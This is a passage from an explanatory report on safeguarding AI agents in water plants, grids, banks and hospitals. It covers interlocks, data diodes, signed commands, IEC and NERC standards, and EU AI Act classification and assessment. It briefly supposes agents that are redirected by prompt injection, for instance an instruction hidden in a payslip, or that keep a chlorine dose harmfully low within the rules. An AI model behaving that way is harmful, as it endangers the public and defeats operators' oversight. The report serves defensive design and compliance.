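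The safety system has its own chlorine sensor and controller, and it is wired directly to the pump's power supply. It accepts no commands from the plant's network, so the agent cannot control it. When the system stops the pump, it also closes the outlet, because undisinfected water is dangerous too. The town then draws on stored water. The system also closes the outlet if chlorine falls below 0.5 mg/L. The plant also has an interlock, a fixed rule that blocks an action unless a condition is met. This one prevents the dosing pump from running unless water is flowing past it.

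If the agent signs its request for 20 mg/L with a valid key, the signature check passes even though the dose is wrong. The operator should refuse the request. If the operator approves it by mistake, the range limit prevents the full dose, and the rate limit gives staff 75 minutes to notice. If someone has altered the controller's limits, the safety system still stops the pump at 4 mg/L.

None of these limits ensures the right dose. If the river turns muddy and the water needs 2.5 mg/L, an agent can keep the dose at 2.0 mg/L without breaking any rule. The safety system acts only if the chlorine reading falls below 0.5 mg/L, and by then some poorly disinfected water may have left the plant.

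The limits also depend on who can change them. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with other US departments, recommends separate read and write permissions for individual data points in a controller. The plant could let the agent's software write the requested dose but not the range. CISA also advises requiring a second login factor, such as physical access, to change a critical controller's program, and separating control systems from safety systems. Without enough separation, attackers can reach the safety controllers over the network, as they did with the Trisis malware, discovered in 2017 at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia.

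### One-way links

A plant can use a hardware device called a data diode to let an agent observe its equipment without giving it any way to send a command. A transmitter on the plant side sends light down an optical fibre to the agent's side, which has only a receiver and so can't send light back. A firewall can also be set to pass data in one direction, but an attacker or a careless administrator can change its settings.

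Most network software relies on replies confirming that each message has arrived. A diode cannot carry these replies, so a computer on each side has to stand in for the system on the other side. The sender often transmits data more than once because it cannot detect losses.

The December guidance recommends pushing data out of the plant in this way, without giving the AI system permanent access to the OT network. The agent could study chlorine readings and advise the operator to raise the dose, but the operator would enter the new setpoint by hand. A prompt injection could still corrupt the advice, and a tired operator could type it in, so the range limit and the safety system remain necessary. A diode also does not keep the exported data secret. CISA and its partners warn that a central collection of plant data could help an attacker plan a more targeted attack.

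### Why signing commands is harder in a plant

Modbus, a protocol from 1979, is still common in industrial equipment. A basic Modbus command contains a device number, an operation code, a memory location and a value. It has no field for a signature or the sender's identity, so the controller will carry out a command from any computer that can reach it. CISA reports that most OT networks run without authentication or encryption. If a plant follows the May advice to sign an agent's commands, its controllers may therefore be unable to check the signatures.

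Secure versions of industrial protocols have existed for more than two decades, according to a CISA statement quoted by MeriTalk. CISA interviewed owners and operators to find out why so few plants use them, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026). Cost is one obstacle. Plants keep equipment for decades and can replace or update it only during planned shutdowns. A controller installed today may also outlast the signature scheme it uses.

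Timing is another obstacle. An older serial line that carries 9,600 bits a second needs about 0.07 seconds to send a 64-byte Ed25519 signature, but about 2.5 seconds for a 2,420-byte post-quantum one. Either delay is acceptable for a chlorine dose that changes over 40 minutes, but protective equipment in a substation may have to receive a message within a few milliseconds to disconnect a faulty line.

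Many operators worry most about losing control of the plant. A bank can refuse a suspicious payment and let the agent ask again, but if an expired certificate causes a plant to reject a valid command to open a relief valve, the result could be an accident. CISA therefore considers signatures generally safer than full encryption. Equipment can still read a signed, unencrypted command after a certificate expires, so the plant can accept the command and raise an alarm.

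With this choice, an attacker could send unsigned commands that the plant would accept. It is safer to give operators a local control panel behind a locked door, along with emergency accounts that expire quickly and leave a record. As in a hospital, a person should declare the emergency, not the agent.

A plant with old equipment can put a gateway in front of the controller. The agent's software sends a signed request, and the gateway checks it and passes on an ordinary Modbus command. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* points out that this improves security but does not protect traffic beyond the gateway. Someone who connects a laptop between the gateway and the controller can still send commands, so the two should be close together, ideally in the same locked cabinet.

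Many sites lack much simpler protections. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) describes recent attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Many of the affected devices should not have been connected to the internet and had default passwords or none. A plant with such devices would gain more from disconnecting them than from signing an agent's commands.

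### Where AI gives advice and where it has control

In 2016 Google's research company DeepMind reported that an AI system had cut the energy used to cool Google's data centres by up to 40%. The system recommended settings, and staff decided whether to apply them. By 2018 a newer version was controlling the cooling directly. Every five minutes it chose the settings it predicted would use the least energy within safety limits. The data centre's own control system then checked them against limits set by the operators. Staff could take over at any time, and ordinary automation took over if the AI failed. Average energy savings rose from 12% at launch to about 30% after some months.

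Those savings came from the company's own buildings, where it could measure and adjust almost everything. In 2022 DeepMind and the equipment maker Trane reported more modest savings from a later trial at two commercial sites, of 9% and 13% compared with the existing automatic controls.

AI has also controlled chemical production. In 2022, software from Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, ran part of a distillation process for 35 days at a plant now owned by ENEOS Materials. Operators had previously adjusted the valves by hand because conventional automation could not handle the process. The company adopted the software permanently in 2023 and reported that the process used 40% less steam than under manual control. That result is weak evidence of what the software would save at plants where conventional automation already works well.

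Unlike language-model agents, these systems took in measurements and put out a fixed set of control values, so nobody could redirect them with an instruction hidden in a document. Their results support using narrow AI within firm limits but are weak evidence that an agent that reads emails and maintenance reports could do the same job safely.

Electricity grid operators have started by using language models for advice. In 2025 California's grid operator announced a pilot of software that reads reports of power plant and line outages and summarises them for staff. The software does not switch any lines itself, but a wrong summary could still mislead an operator.

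### What operators have to show

An operator who wants to use AI must apply standards that mostly do not cover it. CISA and its partners note that current AI standards mainly suit office systems, and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards of industrial plants. Three sets of industrial standards cover different parts of the problem.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation's (NERC) Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards are binding cybersecurity rules for the high-voltage grid. They cover a computer if its failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. Companies rate their systems as high, medium or low impact, largely according to the power station, substation or control centre each system serves. The rating does not depend on how autonomous an agent is, although software that staff can ignore may fall outside the standards.

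For medium- and high-impact systems, companies must control electronic access, document and authorise changes, and keep evidence for auditors. They must report a serious cyber incident within an hour of identifying it. Penalties can exceed $1 million per violation per day. According to *Broken Barriers*, a blog post by the security vendor Agilicus, the CIP-003-9 standard applies to low-impact sites such as renewable energy farms from April 2026. It requires companies to be able to detect and disable suppliers' remote access, which would probably include access by an agent that a supplier runs from its own servers. These standards protect the agent's connection to the grid but do not test whether its decisions are good.

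**IEC 61511.** This international standard covers safety systems in process plants, such as the device that stops the chlorine pump. The operator must identify hazards, decide how much each protection has to reduce the risk, and test the safety system throughout its life. The calculation is

accidents per year = dangerous events per year × PFD,

where PFD is the probability that the safety system fails when the plant needs it. Suppose the plant's ordinary controls allow a dangerous overdose to develop once in 20 years, and the company accepts one accident in 10,000 years. The PFD must then be at most 0.0001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.002. This corresponds to safety integrity level (SIL) 2, which covers values from 0.001 to 0.01.

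If the company adds an agent and dangerous overdoses begin to develop once every two years, the PFD must fall to 0.0002, which requires the stricter SIL 3. The plant would need a better safety system even though the agent never interacts with it. It is hard to estimate how often the agent will cause such events, particularly if its developer keeps updating the model. A cautious operator would give the agent no credit for preventing accidents and make the other layers strong enough to cope with its mistakes.

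The IEC 62443 series covers the security of industrial control systems. An operator divides the plant into zones with similar security needs and controls the connections between them, called conduits. The agent could have its own zone, with one conduit to the supervisory system and none to the safety system. Each zone gets a target security level from 1 to 4, based on the skill and resources of the attackers it must resist. A conduit that meets the highest level can still carry a command for the wrong dose from a genuine agent, so IEC 62443 cannot replace IEC 61511.

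The two IEC standards are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires them. Nuclear power is regulated more strictly, because operators need prior approval for some changes to a plant. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2023 strategy for AI sorts uses into four levels, from software that assists a person's decision to software that acts without human intervention. The commission expects to look more closely at the higher levels. The bank regulator similarly considers how much of a decision is handed over to software.

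US water plants face fewer requirements. NERC's standards do not cover them, and the Environmental Protection Agency withdrew a 2023 memorandum on cybersecurity checks after several states sued. Federal law requires water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess risks to their electronic systems and certify every five years that they have done so, but it sets no test for an AI agent. The federal limit on chlorine in drinking water, an annual average of 4 mg/L, applies whether a person or an agent chooses the dose.

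## The EU AI Act: assessment before a high-risk system is sold or used

A US water plant can start using an AI agent without showing a regulator any test results. In the European Union, the company behind the agent may have to assess it first. The EU AI Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024) requires an assessment of every "high-risk" AI system, including some agents in banks, hospitals and utilities. Whether an agent is high-risk depends mainly on the job its maker intends it to do, and much less on how freely it acts.

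The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system and markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system in its work. A bank that builds its own agent is both. The duties for high-risk systems begin in December 2027 at the earliest.

### Classification by intended purpose

A system can be high-risk for two reasons. The first is that it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the law on that product already requires an outside check. The second is that its intended purpose appears in Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, including infrastructure, employment and essential services. The intended purpose is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents, so an advertisement can help make a system high-risk.

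*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that this approach combines a general judgment by lawmakers with an assessment of the particular system. A provider can exempt a system on the list if it only performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type, or prepares material for an assessment without influencing the result. A provider can also exempt a system that improves work a person has finished or detects departures from earlier decisions. No exemption applies if the system profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate matters such as their finances or health.

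The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat several agents as one system if their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose, so a developer cannot avoid the rules by splitting the job into exempt parts. Adding human approval does not change a system's class under the guidelines, whereas the US bank regulator suggests that banks consider human oversight when they set a tier. The guidelines are not binding. The final version was due by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026).

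### Which agents are high-risk in the three sectors

| Sector | High-risk | Outside the high-risk class |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | Judging whether a person can repay a loan; assessing risk or setting prices for life and health insurance | Paying bills; detecting financial fraud; rating a company's credit |
| Health care | Suggesting diagnoses, if the software is a medical device that needs outside review; ranking emergency patients | Fetching a lab result; booking a visit |
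| Infrastructure | Monitoring water pressure as a safety component | Cutting energy costs; summarising outage reports |

An agent that only pays bills is not high-risk under the Act, even if it could empty a customer's account, because Annex III does not list payments. The high-risk class is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, such as freedom from discrimination, rather than to prevent financial losses in general. Europe's rule that a payment approval must name the amount and the payee still applies to the agent. The US bank regulator's approach could put the same agent in the strictest tier.

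According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), an agent that suggests diagnoses from patient data must comply with both the AI Act and medical device law if it meets the legal definition of a medical device. An agent that recommends a blood test is much closer to meeting that definition than one that types up a physician's spoken order for the test, which is clerical work.

In infrastructure, only safety components count as high-risk, and the European Commission interprets the Act as covering them only at utilities that a national government has designated as critical. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, also narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude systems that only improve performance or convenience.

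A physical safeguard can affect whether an agent is classed as high-risk. Under the Commission's draft, assessors should consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. The draft treats a maintenance tool for gas pipelines as not high-risk, noting that the existing safety systems keep working independently. But it also lists detecting worn parts as a possible safety function, so a tool described as "maintenance" could still be high-risk.

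The chlorine agent in the earlier example is hard to classify. Its developer could describe it as a way to save chemicals, and the plant has an independent device that stops the pump. But a wrong dose could still make people ill before that device reacts.

### What the provider must have ready

Before marketing a high-risk system, the provider needs:

- **Risk management.** The provider must identify risks from the intended use and from foreseeable misuse, reduce them, and test the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. This work continues for as long as the system is in use.
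- **Suitable data.** The data for training and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider must also look for bias that could lead to discrimination.
- **Technical documentation.** An authority must be able to learn from it how the system works and how the provider tested it. The provider keeps it for ten years.
- **Automatic logs.** The system must record events that help people to trace its operation and notice problems.
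- **Human oversight.** The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. The design must also help them avoid trusting it too readily.
- **Accuracy and cybersecurity.** The provider must state how accurate the system is and protect it against attacks, including corrupted training data and inputs designed to cause errors.

The provider must also write instructions for deployers and run a quality management system, a set of procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum score, so providers need technical standards to determine what level is enough.

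### Who does the assessment, and when

| System | Duties begin | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring; life and health insurance | 2 December 2027 | The provider |
| Safety components of critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | 2 December 2027 | The provider, if it fully applies harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body |
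| AI in medical devices that need outside review | 2 August 2028 | A notified body, as part of the device's review |

A notified body is an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. For AI in medical devices, it checks compliance with both the AI Act and medical device law. The Food and Drug Administration's reviews play a similar role in the United States.

Self-assessment is a weaker check than outside assessment, because nobody outside the company has to examine a lending agent before the company sells it. National authorities can demand the documents later, and for a large company, fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *Article 43* of the Act lets the European Commission extend outside assessment to credit, insurance and infrastructure without a new law.

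The dates come from the 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The original dates were 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2027 for regulated products. EU banks welcomed the delay (Clancy, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, 2026). But the duty to tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot has applied since August 2026.

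One reason for the delay was the lack of harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a provider follows these standards, its system is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month. A developer can therefore organise its procedures around the quality management standard, but it has no finished standard yet for measuring an agent's accuracy or resistance to attack.

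The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply to a system already on the market when they begin, unless its design later changes significantly. This gives developers a reason to launch in November 2027, before the duties begin, although later replacing the agent's model could end the exemption. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

### A lending agent, from classification to declaration

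In this invented case, a software company sells an agent to banks. The agent reads an applicant's bank statements, estimates whether the person can repay a personal loan of up to €20,000, and recommends a decision. A loan officer approves or refuses the loan, and a separate payment program sends the money if the officer approves it.

The agent is high-risk because it evaluates a person's ability to repay. It also profiles the applicant, so no exemption applies, even with the loan officer's approval. If the company used one agent to read statements and another to score applicants, the two would count as one system. The payment program acts only after the decision, so it could fall outside the high-risk class if it is genuinely separate.

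The company starts by listing what could go wrong. The agent could refuse people who would have repaid, treat some groups worse than others, or obey an instruction hidden in an uploaded payslip. The company then tests for each problem. Suppose it runs the agent on the records of 1,000 men and 1,000 women who repaid earlier loans, and the agent recommends refusing 80 of the men and 160 of the women. The wrongful refusal rates are

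80 ÷ 1,000 = 8% for men and 160 ÷ 1,000 = 16% for women.

The company must investigate and address this gap, but the Act does not specify how small it must be. The test data are also limited to people who received loans, so they contain no information about rejected applicants who might have repaid.

Testing for ethnic bias may require data on ethnicity, which European privacy law restricts. The Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data for this purpose under strict safeguards. The Digital Omnibus extended this permission to deployers, so the bank can run its own test.

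Technical limits on the agent's actions count as evidence for some requirements but do little for others.

| Requirement | Evidence from a technical limit | What the company must show in other ways |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | The payment server rejects any loan above €20,000 | The company has looked for harm to applicants, including wrongful refusals |
| Data quality and bias | An access token keeps the agent away from data it should not use | The data represent the people who will apply, and the company has tested for bias |
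| Logs | A gateway records every tool call in a log the agent cannot edit | The log helps people trace a bad recommendation |
| Human oversight | No money leaves until the loan officer decides | The officer can understand and challenge the recommendation |
| Accuracy | None | The agent reaches the stated accuracy in tests |
| Cybersecurity | The agent has no tool for sending applicants' data outside the bank | False or poisoned documents rarely change the score |

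The limits mostly prevent the agent from doing too much. A wrongful refusal involves no forbidden tool call and no payment, so a gateway would let it through. The company needs statistical tests and good data to find that kind of error.

Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps of the self-assessment. The company checks its quality management system, compares the technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring the agent after sale match the documentation. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity, taking responsibility for the agent's compliance. Finally, it adds the CE mark and registers the agent in an EU database.

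A substantial modification requires a new assessment. If a system keeps learning after its sale, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment are not substantial modifications. Replacing the lending agent's model would probably be one, because the earlier test results might no longer hold.

### What the bank, hospital or utility must do

A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, put trained people in charge of oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. It must make sure any input data it controls suit the system's purpose. If it finds a serious incident, it must tell the provider and the authorities immediately.

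The bank has further duties because the lending agent affects individuals. Before first using the agent, the bank must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights, identify which groups the agent could harm, and set out what it will do if that happens. The software company cannot make this assessment well because it does not know the bank's customers. The bank must also tell applicants that it uses the agent, and applicants whom the bank refuses can ask for an explanation of the agent's role in the decision.

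A public hospital must assess effects on fundamental rights before it uses an agent to rank emergency patients, a use that Annex III lists as high-risk. It does not have to do so for an agent that is high-risk only as a medical device. A utility does not have to do this assessment for agents that serve as its safety components. If an agent causes a serious and irreversible disruption of the water supply, the agent's provider must report it within two days of becoming aware of it.

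### Does one agent have one purpose?

Classification by purpose works well for the lending agent, which does one job. A general agent might both pay invoices and compare loan applicants. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that this adaptability makes it difficult to know in advance how an agent will be used. The provider also cannot test for every use, and a test of whether the agent selects suitable invoices does not show whether it treats borrowers fairly.

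The European Commission's draft would treat a broadly marketed agent as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses from its instructions, contracts and advertising. A single line in the terms of service would not be enough. DLA Piper (2026) notes that many providers promote their products for work such as recruitment. A provider would have to either exclude high-risk uses or prepare evidence for them, even though most of its customers never need them. A written exclusion does not stop the agent from doing the work, so the provider would do better to add a technical limit, such as not connecting the agent to credit files.

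The usual reply is that the deployer decides what a general agent is used for. The agent scores borrowers only if a bank gives it applications and uses its answers. *AI Agents Under EU Law* advises providers to ask what deployers will use an agent for and which uses are reasonably foreseeable. Under Article 25 of the Act, a bank that turns a general agent into a credit scorer becomes the provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. This is sensible because the bank knows its borrowers and can restrict the agent's tools and data to the approved job.

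The reply is weaker when nobody makes a deliberate choice. A loan officer could paste 40 applications into the bank's general assistant and ask which applicants look reliable. The bank may not know that it has taken on a provider's duties, and it would have no test results to show an authority. Limiting the data employees can give the assistant would help, but only if the bank has foreseen the problem.

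A bank that deliberately turns a general agent into a high-risk system may still lack the documents it needs. The original provider normally has to help the bank, as the new provider, with information and technical access. But it does not have to hand over its documentation if it clearly stated that nobody may turn the agent into a high-risk system. That statement, which also keeps the general agent out of the high-risk class, can therefore leave the bank unable to complete its assessment. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how Article 25 divides these responsibilities.
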